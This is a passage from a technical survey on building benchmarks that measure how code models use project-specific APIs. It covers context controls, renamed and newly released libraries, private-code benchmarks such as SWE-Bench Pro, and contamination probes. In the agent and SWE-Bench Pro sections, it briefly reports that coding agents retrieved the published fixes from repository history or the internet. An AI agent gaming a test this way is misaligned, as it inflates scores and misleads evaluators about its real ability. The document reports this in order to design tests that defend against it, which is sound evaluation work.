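Ding and colleagues ran a small model, StarCoderBase-1B, on every prompt without any cross-file context and discarded the tasks it completed exactly, fewer than 10% of the total. They also removed tasks whose answer appeared word for word in another file of the project. Annotators then checked 150 of the remaining tasks and found that nearly every answer contained a name that required another file. They could predict the answer from the open file in 2% of cases, and thought they possibly could in about another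 10%.

A one-billion-parameter model is a weak filter by current standards, and a new benchmark should use much stronger ones. But using a single strong model would bias the benchmark against that model, because the filter would remove the tasks it solves by lucky guesses and keep those its competitors solve that way. It would be fairer to run models from several developers and drop any task that at least one of them solves without seeing the other file.

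### Removing earlier calls

A task can pass all these checks and still be easy if the file already contains a similar call. Suppose the hotel program has a `take_deposit` method near the top that calls `pp.process_payment(guest_name, deposit)`. A model that has to write the same kind of call at check-out can copy the first one and change the last argument without knowing anything about `payment_processing.py`.

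*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) measures how much context from other files matters when a model predicts the next line of Python or Java code. It has three settings. In the cross-file-first setting, the missing line is the first in its file to use a particular module from elsewhere in the project. In the cross-file-random setting, the line uses such a module after its first use in the file. The in-file setting uses lines that involve no other file, to check that the extra context does no harm.

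Every model scored between 9 and 13 points higher on later uses than on first uses, in both languages. In Python, for example, Codex scored 26.7% on first uses and 39.4% on later ones. The prompts already included the relevant definitions from other files, so the models gained from an earlier example even when they had the definition. First uses may also be inherently harder lines, which would explain some of the gap.

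Researchers still use this control. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (November 2026) builds its data from RepoBench and states the rule more strictly, requiring that the file contain no identical or similar earlier call. In the hotel example, this means using the call in `take_deposit` as the target, not the check-out call.

Picking the first use is not enough if the model can also see the code below the gap. Many editors provide this code, and it helps. On *DevEval*, GPT-4 passed 47.4% of tasks when it saw only the code above the function and 53.0% when it also saw the code below. In the hotel file, the code below includes the check-out call, so the designer would have to hide that call too or end the prompt at the cursor.

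The model may also have learned the earlier calls in training. Finkler and colleagues had this problem when they tuned small models on the two private codebases and tested them on code from the same projects. One is a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++, and the other is a Java platform with 1.3 million. The scores matched what users experienced only after the team kept every file that supplied a test case out of the tuning data. Files in these projects are long, and parts of the same file tend to resemble each other more than they resemble other files. A model that had trained on the rest of a file therefore scored better on the missing part than it would on new code. Anyone who tests a model tuned on company code should hold out whole files, because holding out only the tested lines leaves the same kind of clue in the tuning data that RepoBench removes from the prompt.

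### Keeping out later code

Most repository-level benchmarks copy the latest version of a project and ask the model to write a function that may be several years older than the rest of the code. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Django. The target function dates from January 2019, but the search tool that gathered context for the model found a similar function from September 2022. With this help, which the original programmer could not have had, the model got the task right.

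The opposite error can also occur. In a second example, from January 2015, the project once contained a function very similar to the target, but a developer later deleted it. The model had to work without that function and failed.

Zheng and colleagues measured the overall effect using 400 functions, half in Python and half in Java, that developers had added through pull requests. For each one, they rolled the repository back to the commit just before the function was added. They tested seven models with this older code and with the latest version, using several ways of choosing context. Scores were lower with the older code in every comparison, by 10.0% to 61.1%.

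These are relative changes, and the largest ones come from low scores. The 61.1% is a drop from 18% to 7% for a small model in Java. With context from a search tool, GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 26.5% in Python, which is still a large drop. It solved 15 Python tasks with the latest version that it failed with the rolled-back one, and it solved no tasks with the rolled-back version alone, so deleted code mattered much less than code added later.

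The effect was also largest for functions that call code outside their class, which matter most to a test of project-specific APIs. Scores on these functions dropped by 30.9% on average, compared with 14.0% for functions that depend only on their own class.

In the latest version of the hotel project, a new refunds module and some tests might call `process_payment` with both arguments in the right order, which would give away the answer. The function might also have gained a `currency` parameter, in which case the original call would now be wrong. Rolling the project back to just before the target call was added solves both problems. But if one pull request added both `process_payment` and the call to it, the rollback also removes the definition, and the model has nothing to look up. The designer then has to restore the definition or drop the task. Rolling back doesn't prevent contamination,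 since the model may have trained on every version of the project.

Code that calls the target function is a special case. It usually appears to have been written after the function, because a call can't run until the function exists. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, argue that developers often write the main logic first and the functions it needs afterwards, so the calling code is part of the specification. Their example is `fetch_user_config(uid)`. If the caller only needs a user's saved settings, the function can read a file and return its contents. If the caller builds a home page, it may need a language and a list of features even when the file is missing. The signature is the same, but an implementation that works for the first caller would break the second.

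Their benchmark, CallerEval, therefore gives the model the calling code and tests whether the new function does what that code requires. This is compatible with HumanEvo's rule as long as the caller was written before the function. In CallerEval, the model writes the API instead of calling it, but the same reasoning applies to a target call in the hotel program. If the next line reads `if not paid: hold_luggage()`, the model can infer that the call should return true or false. A programmer would see that line when filling a gap but not when writing from top to bottom, so the designer has to decide which situation the task represents.

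### Giving every model the same conditions

A benchmark that gets all of this right can still compare models unfairly, because models differ in how much they can read and what they can do. The software environment is the simplest part to fix. Zheng and colleagues set up a separate environment for each project version, with the Python release and outside packages it required. Without this, a correct call can fail because a package has changed since the developers wrote the code.

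Context length is easier to overlook. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can accept only a limited number at once. In the original CrossCodeEval experiments, the limit was 2,048 tokens for CodeGen, 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8,192 for StarCoder, so some models could see more of a long file than others. At most 512 tokens came from other files. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reported new CrossCodeEval results with up to 12,800 tokens from other files, 25 times as many, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. RepoBench handles context length better by offering separate task sets with prompts of up to 1,925 and 7,685 tokens.

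The mix of code in the prompt matters as well as the amount. A model that receives only the signature of `process_payment` has an easier job than one that has to find it among 20 other functions, or distractors. In the RepoBench tasks that combine searching with completion, at least ten pieces of code are candidates for the prompt, and the average is 24 in Python. Distractors do not always hurt. Codex's score on first uses in Python changed by less than a point when Liu and colleagues filled the rest of its prompt with randomly chosen code. But in a failure that *DevEval* describes, GPT-3.5 called `create_connection`, which did not exist, even though the right function, `connect`, was near the top of its prompt of about 1,000 lines.

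Access to tools can change how models rank. Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, tested three models on their RepoExec benchmark, then showed each model the error messages from its code and let it try again up to three times. On the first attempt, CodeLlama passed 39.4% of tasks, WizardCoder 34.4% and GPT-3.5 27.0%. After three rounds of corrections, WizardCoder passed 42.5% and GPT-3.5 42.0%, while CodeLlama stayed at 39.4% and fell from first to last. If only one of the models had been able to run its code, the comparison would have shown little about how well they use APIs.

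For the hotel task, a complete set of conditions might specify Python 3.12, a prompt of up to 4,000 tokens, the full text of both imported modules, three unrelated modules as distractors, and no tools. The exact values matter less than using the same ones for every model and publishing them with the scores.

### RepoEval, DevEval and RepoExec compared

Few benchmarks include all of these controls. DevEval and RepoExec both require models to write Python function bodies, but they take almost opposite approaches to context.

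DevEval aims for tasks that resemble ordinary code. It started with 590,365 functions from 500 popular projects and found usable tests for only 3,764 of them. Thirteen developers spent about 674 hours writing descriptions of the functions, then labelled the project code that each reference solution uses, including the file and class that define each name. The final 1,874 functions match the 500 projects in their mix of dependencies. About 30% of these dependencies are defined in another file, and the rest are in the same class or file as the function. In the original experiments, the models saw at most the file that contained the function, so they did not see the definitions of that 30%.

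RepoExec has 355 tasks and gives the model an oracle context, which contains only the project code that the task needs. A program traces which functions, classes and variables the reference solution uses and puts them in the prompt. The context comes in three versions: full definitions, signatures with descriptions, and signatures alone. The tracing covers only what the solution uses directly. If the solution calls `process_payment`, the prompt will include that function but not necessarily the helpers it calls. (In the RepoEval experiments, "oracle" instead means searching the project with the help of the correct answer.)

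| Control | RepoEval | DevEval | RepoExec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for another file | Not checked | Labelled by hand; 30% of dependencies | Found by static analysis; 22.8% of tasks |
| Earlier calls | May be visible | May be visible | Only inside the supplied definitions |
| Later code | Copies from January 2023, no rollback | Releases from November 2023, no rollback | Little can leak, as the prompt holds only needed code |
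| Context length | 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5, 2,048 for CodeGen | The function's own file, or nothing | Three fixed levels, averaging 180 to 363 tokens |
| Distractors | Up to 10 pieces of retrieved code | The rest of the file | None |
| Tools | None | None | None, except in the error-correction experiment |

RepoExec has the tightest control over what the model sees, but only about 81 of its tasks involve another file. A score near 40% on those tasks would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to separate similar models. DevEval has many more cross-file dependencies, and its labels identify them. A better test would take DevEval's labelled cross-file tasks, roll each project back as HumanEvo does, and supply the definitions in RepoExec's three forms.

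### When an agent can search the repository

The four controls so far assume that someone else chooses what the model reads. Letting a coding agent choose for itself affects each control differently.

Evaluators of agents must still show that a task needs another file, since an agent that can finish the task from the open file has no reason to search. But they should interpret failures differently. A model that writes `tp.analyze` from a fixed prompt may never have been given the right name, whereas an agent that writes it could have looked in `text_processing.py` and either didn't or still got the call wrong.

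Hiding earlier calls is much less effective when the model is an agent that can search the whole project. RepoBench's rule applies to one file, but an agent can search for `process_payment(` and copy a call from any other. Programmers do this routinely, so a benchmark of practical usefulness has no reason to prevent it. Copying is a problem only if the benchmark tests whether a model can work from a definition without examples. In that case, the target should be the first call to the API in the project. The project's history is a good source of such tasks, because every function once had no callers.

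Later code is a bigger risk when the model is an agent. A search tool that returns ten pieces of code may miss the one that gives the answer away, but an agent can keep looking until it finds it. Restoring the old files is not enough, because a Git repository normally stores its whole history, and if the later commits are still there, an agent can read the original solution with one command. The designer has to delete those commits, make sure that the test environment doesn't contain a newer installed copy of the project, and block internet access if the project is public. HumanEvo's figures come from fixed ways of selecting context, and the inflation for an agent could well be larger.

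Equal conditions now mean the same tools and the same limits on steps, tokens and time. Comparisons with older results need particular care. *GraphCodeAgent* (2025) uses 1,825 DevEval tasks to test an agent that searches the project, while the original DevEval paper has 1,874 tasks and showed its models at most one file. If an agent does better than those models, the cause could be the search, a stronger underlying model or the different set of tasks. Running the same model on identical tasks with and without the search tools would isolate the effect of the search.

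Even a perfect agent benchmark would not replace tests with a fixed prompt. An editor that must suggest the next line within half a second has no time for an agent to explore the repository, so all four controls apply in full to that use.

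## Obtaining APIs that the model has not seen

A benchmark can fail because the model learned the API in training, even with well-chosen target calls, rolled-back projects and equal prompts. To get code that is new to a model, designers can write it themselves, rename a library the model knows, use a library released after the model's training cutoff, or obtain a company's private code. Most of the benchmarks below suited the models their designers tested, but several are no longer reliable for later models because the code is no longer new to them.

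### Code written for the test

The hotel-booking example comes from APIEval, a benchmark that Nashid and colleagues wrote by hand. They listed ideas for small applications that could use the classes in ClassEval, a benchmark in which a model writes whole classes. They chose 14 and wrote each in Python and Java, with a different author leading each version. The average application has 76 lines and seven imports, five of them from the project. The imported packages hold most of the code, about 6,000 lines in Python and 4,200 in Java.

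The team then turned the calls in these applications into 552 tasks. In 272 of them, the model is given the code from the top of the class down to the call and has to complete the call. The team skipped calls to well-known libraries, including operations on Java's `Map`, because a model would already have learned them. The other 280 tasks are requests in natural language, such as "how to process payment with PaymentProcessor?" The team wrote some themselves and had GPT-4 phrase others as a developer might.

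The work took about 120 person-hours, or 13 minutes per task. The time per task was low partly because each application file supplies about 20 tasks, and partly because scoring compares the model's call with the expected one, so nobody had to write unit tests. But 20 tasks from one file are weaker evidence than 20 from different projects, since a single mistake about one package can make a model fail many of them. Later calls in a file may also be easier, because the prompt includes the earlier ones.

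The main weakness of APIEval is its reliance on ClassEval, which has been public since August 2023. Nashid and colleagues present this as a strength because ClassEval's classes resemble realistic object-oriented code, but a model could have learned some of the supposedly unseen classes from ClassEval. The GPT-4 version they tested came out in June 2023, so it probably did not train on ClassEval, but any model trained since then may have. A designer who copies the method should write the imported packages from scratch too.

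Handwritten code can also be too tidy. The authors agreed on uniform formatting and meaningful names, which may help explain why GPT-4 could guess so many of the function names from the open file alone. Real projects are less consistent. For example, a hotel company might have `process_payment` for cards and an older function, `settle2`, for cash. Designers who want realistic difficulty have to add some of this inconsistency deliberately.

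A model can write the code and tasks instead, but the results can be poor. In a trial described in *To See is Not to Master*, DeepSeek-V3 received the full documentation of ndonnx, a recent Python library for arrays, and wrote 200 programming tasks with solutions. Of these samples, 46% had obvious runtime errors and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions. Today's models would make fewer mistakes, but they would probably still use names that other models would predict, which is a serious fault in a test of unfamiliar names.

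Code written for a test stays unseen until someone publishes or leaks it, so the designer has more control over how long it stays usable than with a public library. People can also check every task as they write it. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models. It gave better human oversight as a reason for preferring this approach.

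### A known library under new names

Renaming an existing library's API takes even less work, because the tasks and tests already exist. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts with two sets of 101 problems. PandasEval uses Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, and NumpyEval uses NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. The researchers replaced the library's vocabulary by hand throughout each set, turning PandasEval into MonkeyEval and NumpyEval into BeatNumEval. They also reworded the documentation so that a model could not recognise it.

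Here is one problem before and after the change, with shortened comments:

```python
# PandasEval
import pandas as pd
def select_rows_from_column(df, col_name, values):
    # Select rows from a DataFrame whose value in col_name is in values.
    return df[df[col_name].isin(values)]

# MonkeyEval
import monkey as mk
def select_rows_from_column(kf, col_name, values):
    # Select rows from a KnowledgeFrame whose value in col_name is in values.
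    return kf[kf[col_name].incontain(values)]
```

The list of replacement names for Pandas has about 65 entries. For example, `DataFrame`, the Pandas name for a table, becomes `KnowledgeFrame`, `dropna` becomes `sipna`, and `merge` becomes `unioner`. Some Pandas methods, such as `sum` and `any`, share their names with built-in Python functions, so a blind search-and-replace would break ordinary code.

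Codex solved 18.88% of the Pandas problems and 1.47% of the Monkey problems with a single attempt. CodeGen, a much smaller model with 350 million parameters, solved 14.24% and 0.95%, respectively. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex still solved only 7.31% of the Monkey problems, compared with 64.37% of the Pandas problems.

The problems in this comparison ask for the same operations and differ only in their words. No other source of unseen APIs allows such a close comparison. However, the models had no documentation for the Monkey library in this experiment, and nobody could work out `incontain` from the prompt. The fall therefore shows how much the models relied on names they remembered, not how well they would use an unfamiliar API that they could look up.

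Renaming may not hide the library's design. The two solutions above both call a method that marks each row as true or false, then put the result in square brackets to keep the true rows. A programmer who knows Pandas would need only the name `incontain` to write the second one. If a model also recognises Pandas behind the new names, the test measures its ability to translate names rather than the harder skill of learning how an unfamiliar library behaves.

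Zan and colleagues gathered some evidence on this by giving models the documentation of exactly the APIs each problem needed. In 2022, the documentation consisted of each API's name, signature and a one-sentence description. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with a later Codex model and added usage examples. The table shows pass@1 and includes TorchDataEval, which uses a library that really was new at the time.

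| Benchmark | Codex, no documentation | Codex, documentation | Later Codex, no documentation | Later Codex, documentation and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonkeyEval | 1.47% | 3.58% | 3.40% | 19.16% |
| BeatNumEval | 6.95% | 8.59% | 20.18% | 32.84% |
| TorchDataEval | 7.16% | 25.03% | 8.08% | 44.80% |

Having the new names helped the earlier Codex recover only about an eighth of what it had lost between the Pandas and Monkey versions, so it apparently did not connect `KnowledgeFrame` with the `DataFrame` it knew. The later model gained far more, but it isn't possible to say how much of the loss it recovered, because there is no Pandas score for it and the two papers sampled answers differently. Still, the trend suggests that renaming hides much less of the Pandas design from strong models than from weak ones. Current models are far more capable than either Codex, and most would probably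 recognise Pandas from `import monkey as mk` and a few signatures.

The NumPy problems show more clearly that renaming leaves a library's design unchanged. Many of them depend on expressions such as `a[:,None]+b*2`, which reshapes one array and adds it to another. This expression contains no function name to replace, so a model can write it from memory in either version. CodeGen's score fell by 73% on the NumPy problems, compared with 93% on the Pandas ones.

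A designer can hide more by changing what the functions do. Suppose `incontain` returned a list of row numbers instead of true and false values. The solution above would then fail, and a model that relied on its memory of Pandas would get the answer wrong even if it used the right function name. Changing the order of arguments or the default values would have a similar effect. But each change requires new library code and new tests, so this soon takes almost as much work as writing an API from scratch.

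MonkeyEval's answers have been on GitHub since 2022, so its names are no longer unseen. This matters less than it would for other benchmarks, because a designer can make new names for every round of testing. With a coding agent, the names also have to change in places that don't appear in a fixed prompt, such as error messages and the installed library's source code. A single error message that mentions a `DataFrame` would reveal the original library. Renaming the APIs throughout a repository can also help detect contamination, which the next section covers.

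### Libraries newer than the model

A library released after a model's training cutoff has, in principle, a new design as well as new names. TorchData, a Python library for building data pipelines, was such a library in 2022. CodeGen's GitHub training data ended before October 2021, and Zan and colleagues found no public code on GitHub that used TorchData. They wrote 50 problems based on the examples in its documentation, and two experienced volunteers then checked the problems. About 60% of the problems need one API, 30% need two and the rest need more.

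In one problem, the model has a pipeline containing 1, 2 and 3 and must repeat it six times. The right method is `cycle`, which takes the number of repetitions, but a model that had never seen TorchData might well write `repeat`.

TorchDataEval soon became outdated as a test of unseen APIs. *To See is Not to Master* dates the library's release to December 2021, while Zan and colleagues give May 2022 in their later paper. Both dates are well before the training cutoffs of most models now in use. Researchers still used the benchmark for years, though *To See is Not to Master* warns that gains on it are no longer convincing evidence of skill with private libraries. The benchmark's problems are especially vulnerable to contamination because they follow examples in the documentation, so a model trained on the documentation has seen something close to the answers.

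The 2023 paper added TorchDataComplexEval, with 50 harder problems adapted from GitHub projects that used the library. These problems often need more than ten APIs, which is closer to real work. The later Codex model solved 15.80% of them with documentation and examples, about a third of its score on the simpler set. But the projects are public, so the original solutions can enter training data along with the library.

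To replace TorchDataEval, *To See is Not to Master* introduces two benchmarks, NdonnxEval with 169 tasks and NumbaEval with 187. The first uses ndonnx, and the second uses numba-cuda, which lets Python programs run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The researchers chose the libraries by four criteria:

1. The library is recent, so models are unlikely to have seen much of it.
2. It has enough functions to support tasks that combine several of them. The version of ndonnx they used has 179 APIs, and numba-cuda has 725.
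3. It does something useful and runs in an ordinary test environment.
4. Its developers maintain it and provide usable documentation.

Five annotators wrote programming requests that a developer might plausibly make. They avoided the documentation's examples and left out anything that a single obvious call or standard Python could solve. GPT-5.2 drafted some of the tests, but people reviewed all of them. Two annotators checked each task independently, and another person wrote a reference solution to confirm that it could be solved. The average task needs 4.56 APIs in NdonnxEval and 6.73 in NumbaEval, and has about nine tests in both.

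The project took more than 150 person-hours, or at least 25 minutes per task. This is about twice APIEval's figure, though the project's tasks are larger and have tests that run the code.

Both libraries only partly meet the first criterion. They first came out in June 2024, and the benchmarks use versions from December 2025 and February 2026. The researchers therefore tested open models from 2023 and 2024, whose training data probably did not include those versions. Newer models may have seen both libraries, so even when the benchmarks were released, they could not reliably test many leading models on unseen APIs.

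A recent release date is also weak evidence that the API is new. The ndonnx functions in the paper's sample tasks include `asarray`, `multiply` and `where`. NumPy has functions with the same names, and both versions of `where` take a condition followed by two alternatives. Similarly, numba-cuda continues the GPU support that the older Numba compiler had included for years. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, solved 35.9% of NumbaEval without documentation. According to the paper, models can solve some tasks without calling the library. Knowledge of the older Numba code probably also helped.

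Designers can reduce this problem by comparing a candidate library with older ones and building tasks around functions that have no close equivalent. They can also target functions added in the latest version, although the model may then get useful hints from the rest of the library.

Even a truly new library represents project-specific code poorly in one respect, because its developers write documentation for outside users. The fourth criterion also selects for well-documented libraries. Nashid and colleagues point out that many projects have no such documentation. A model that does well with good documentation could still struggle in a company where the only explanation of `process_payment` is its source code.

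### SWE-Bench Pro and its three sets of tasks

Private company code is the most realistic source, since it contains the APIs that the whole exercise is about. It is also the hardest to get. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe how Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, approached startups and bought their repositories. The purchased code supplies one of the benchmark's three sets of tasks, and public repositories supply the others:

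| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source code | Tasks and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public | Public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private | Private |

The format follows SWE-bench, but the tasks are larger, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. People also rewrote each description and added a list of requirements. If the tests expect specific names for new functions or classes, the description includes them, but the agent still has to find the existing functions it needs.

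For the public and held-out sets, Scale chose repositories with copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License. These licences let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a program derived from it must generally release that program's source on the same terms. Permissive licences, which most projects in training collections are thought to have, don't require this. Deng and colleagues argue that the requirement makes AI companies less likely to train proprietary models on copyleft code.

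The argument is reasonable but weak. It depends on how companies respond to a legal risk, and they rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check. The law on whether a trained model counts as a derived program is unsettled, so some developers may see little risk. Copyleft code is also as easy to download as other public code.

The held-out set's tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them or tune their agents to them, which makes the set useful for detecting overfitting to the public set. But its repositories are public, so a model may know their internal functions just as well as those in the public set. Only the commercial set offers strong protection against a model having already seen the APIs.

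### Scores on the public and commercial sets

In the paper, the best public score is 43.6%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best commercial score is 17.8%, by Claude Opus 4.1. The difference is not a reliable measure of how much performance drops on private code, because the scores come from different models and possibly different conditions. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page gives GPT-5 a public score of about 23% in one place and 41.8% in another. The two GPT-5 scores probably differ because of the amount of reasoning allowed and the limits on steps and cost, since Scale ran some models with 50 steps and others with 250.

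Scores drop much less where Scale itself compares the same model on both sets. The table adds two later models. Their commercial scores come from a copy of Scale's results that Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, checked in September 2026.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
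| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

With 276 commercial tasks, the margin of error is considerable. The drops for the two Claude models are small enough to be due to chance, but those for GPT-5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 probably are not. All four scores fell, so the commercial set seems to be harder.

The startups' code may be harder for reasons unrelated to training data, such as worse documentation, unusual dependencies or more difficult changes. Separating these causes would require commercial and public tasks matched for difficulty, or a model known to have seen neither set. The differences of 5 to 10 points are therefore a rough upper estimate of the effect of familiarity in these comparisons, though the true effect could be larger if the commercial tasks are easier in other ways.

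The agent's software can affect scores as much as the choice of task set. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran models on the public tasks with different tools. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% with a plain command line and 50.7% with Codex, a 12-point difference that is larger than any drop in the table.

CAIS also collected examples of agents finding the published fixes, either in the repository's history or on the internet. Using private code prevents only the internet searches from succeeding, because a purchased repository usually includes its full commit history.

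The best score on the commercial set rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year, so models can improve on company code they have not seen. Several of the strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had no result on either of Scale's leaderboards when Morph checked. Only Scale can supply the missing results for the commercial set, because it alone controls access to that set.

### Real-SWE and PACE-Bench

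Other organisations have since built tests on private code. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* says that the 113 problems in DeepSWE draw on private repositories. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a smaller test from September 2026, with ten tasks on production code licensed from companies. Each of eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs.

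In one task, a company's invoices are going out without tax. The agent must apply the right rate for each business, leave exempt customers untaxed, and report each sale to an outside tax service once the invoice is settled. The instructions describe only the business rules, so the agent must discover how the existing code represents invoices, customers and exemptions. This task is much closer to the hotel example than HumanEval is, although an agent could also fail by misreading the tax rules.

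Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, had the highest success rate at 38.8%. GPT-6 Astra followed at 33.8%, and the lowest score was 16.2%. The difference between the top two is only four successful runs out of 80.

Repeating each task makes the estimate for that task more precise, but it cannot make up for having only ten tasks. If all ten were equally difficult, the 80 runs would give the top score a standard error of about 5 points. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the extra runs would add no information and the standard error would be about 15 points. The actual standard error is between these two values. Real-SWE is therefore good evidence that leading agents still fail often on this kind of work, but it is too imprecise to show reliably which of the top agents is best.

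Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, took 43 tasks from development records at Alibaba instead of buying them. Each record in their benchmark, PACE-Bench, contains a conversation between a developer and a coding agent, the starting repository, and the changes the developer accepted. The researchers combined the original request and later clarifications into one requirements document. The median reference solution changes 1,465 lines in 15 files, far more than in SWE-Bench Pro.

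PACE-Bench grades code against 750 written criteria instead of tests, because tests would have required rebuilding many of Alibaba's internal services. A language model judges whether the new code meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Its verdicts agreed with those of a panel of human reviewers 95.2% of the time. A task counts as complete if the code scores at least 95 out of 100 and at least partly meets every criterion.

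GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 78.1, but it completed only 6 of the 43 tasks (14.0%). An agent can score well on a task by writing most of a feature, yet leave the feature useless, for example by never connecting it to the rest of the program. Unfinished code and missing connections together accounted for 72% of the lost credit across the eight main models. Missing connections are directly relevant to project-specific APIs, because connecting a feature means using interfaces that other people designed.

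The sample is again small. Six successes in 43 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 27%, and the next-best models using the same agent software completed four tasks each.

### Secrecy, small samples and commercial interests

Private code can still end up in a model's training data. A startup that sells its repository to a benchmark company might also license it to an AI developer for training, and its programmers may have pasted parts of it into a coding assistant. Every test of a hosted model also sends some of the code to the model's developer. An evaluator should check whether the code has already been exposed and get written terms that prevent the seller from licensing it for training and the developer from keeping the prompts.

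Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could find SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks because it could inspect the public set. Outsiders cannot run the same check on the commercial set, which came from a similar process. If a private benchmark gives a surprising result, readers have to trust the evaluator that its tests were fair.

A public companion set helps readers judge private tasks if it is built in the same way and to the same standard. An evaluator can also let an independent group inspect and rerun the private tasks. Or the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of each task, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and release the tasks once they are retired. Readers can then confirm that nobody altered the tasks after seeing the results.

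Larger samples would help too. If two agents had true success rates of about 36%, differing by 5 points, an evaluator would need well over a thousand tasks per agent to detect the difference reliably with separate samples. Fewer would be enough if both agents attempted the same tasks, but ten or 43 would still be far too few. Because licences and working test environments are expensive, tests on private code will probably stay small. They are better suited to finding large differences than to ranking the leading agents.

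The organisations that run these tests often have a stake in the results. Scale sells training data, so it benefits if companies believe that models need more of it to handle private code. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale's leaderboards. Outsiders can't rule out favouritism because the commercial set is secret, though these facts aren't evidence of it.

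Alibaba's position is different but also awkward, because PACE-Bench tests some of its Qwen models, although GPT-5.6 Sol beat them. Liu and colleagues also used the benchmark to improve Alibaba's coding platform. Over three releases with the same underlying model, the platform's average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0 on the same 43 tasks. Studying failures on a set of tasks and then retesting on them is a sensible way to improve a product, but it may fit the platform to those tasks, so the gain on new requests could be smaller.

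A company choosing a coding agent for its own programmers can avoid many of these problems by testing on its own repository. It doesn't need to buy a licence or convince outsiders, and the code contains exactly the APIs the agent will have to use. For researchers who want to publish a comparison that others can repeat, code written from scratch is usually the best choice, with fresh tasks for each round of testing. A renamed library is a useful addition for measuring how much a model relies on memory.

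| Source | Procedure and cost | Realism | How long it stays unseen | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written for the test | Write the project and its tasks; about 13 minutes per task for APIEval, without unit tests | Moderate; small and often too tidy | Until someone publishes or leaks it | Repeatable comparisons of how models use a new API |
| Known library renamed | Replace names in existing tasks, tests and documentation; usually the cheapest | Real design, artificial names | New names last until publication and are easy to replace; the design is already known | Measuring reliance on remembered names |
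| Recent library | Study the library and write tasks; at least 25 minutes each for NdonnxEval and NumbaEval | Real code, but public and unusually well documented | Until a model's training cutoff passes the release date | Testing older models whose cutoffs are known |
| Private code | License a repository or use one's own, then build a working test environment; usually the most expensive | Highest | As long as owners, evaluators and model developers protect it | Choosing an agent for a particular company, or checking results from public code |

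## Checking whether the model already knows the code

A recent release date, a copyleft licence and a private repository are reasons to expect that a model has not seen an API, but none guarantees it. Benchmark designers also need direct evidence, collected separately for each model, because two models released in the same month may have trained on different code.

### Why a date or a licence is not proof

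Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the usual date rule for a task t and a model m:

t is eligible for m only if first_public_at(t) > training_cutoff(m).

Neither date is easy to establish. Programmers may have discussed a problem in a public chat before anyone filed it as an issue, or copied the code to several websites. A company may publish a cutoff without saying whether later rounds of training used newer material. If it publishes no cutoff, evaluators have to guess. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) assumed a date three months before the model's release.

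A repository's creation date is even less reliable, because a new repository can hold old code. One repository in a recent version of RepoBench was created in the last three months of 2023 and contains several Java teaching projects. Wu and colleagues found that a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

Licences offer only partial protection. SWE-Bench Pro's public repositories have copyleft licences, but OpenAI still found some contamination when it tested models for knowledge of the benchmark in early 2026. The cases were rarer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The licences may have helped, but so may the fact that the benchmark was only a few months old.

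If a developer publishes its training data, an evaluator can search it, as Riddell and colleagues did for copies of HumanEval. The leading developers keep theirs private, so outsiders must infer what a model has seen. Recall probes need the least access because they need only a model that answers prompts. BenchChecker also needs the project's public history, SchrodingerRepo needs control of the test environment, and a matched comparison needs tasks that nobody has published.

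### Recall probes

In a recall probe, the evaluator gives the model the start of a passage from the project and sees whether it can continue with the real text. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DevOps-Gym*, used one to choose repositories for a benchmark of about 700 Java and Go tasks. The procedure for each candidate repository was:

1. Take 20 snippets from test files, build files and the settings for automated builds. Tang and colleagues thought these less likely than ordinary code to appear in general training data.
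2. Give the model 50 tokens from each snippet and ask for the next 50.
3. Compare the answer with the real continuation on five measures of similarity. A snippet is high-risk if it exceeds the threshold on any of them, for example if the longest shared run is over 30 tokens.
4. Exclude the repository if 20% or more of its snippets are high-risk.

The rates differed greatly between repositories and between the two models probed:

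| Repository | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| junit-framework (testing tools) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| lazygit (a Git interface) | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| beego (a web framework) | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| fastjson2 (a data-format library) | 40.0% | 73.3% |

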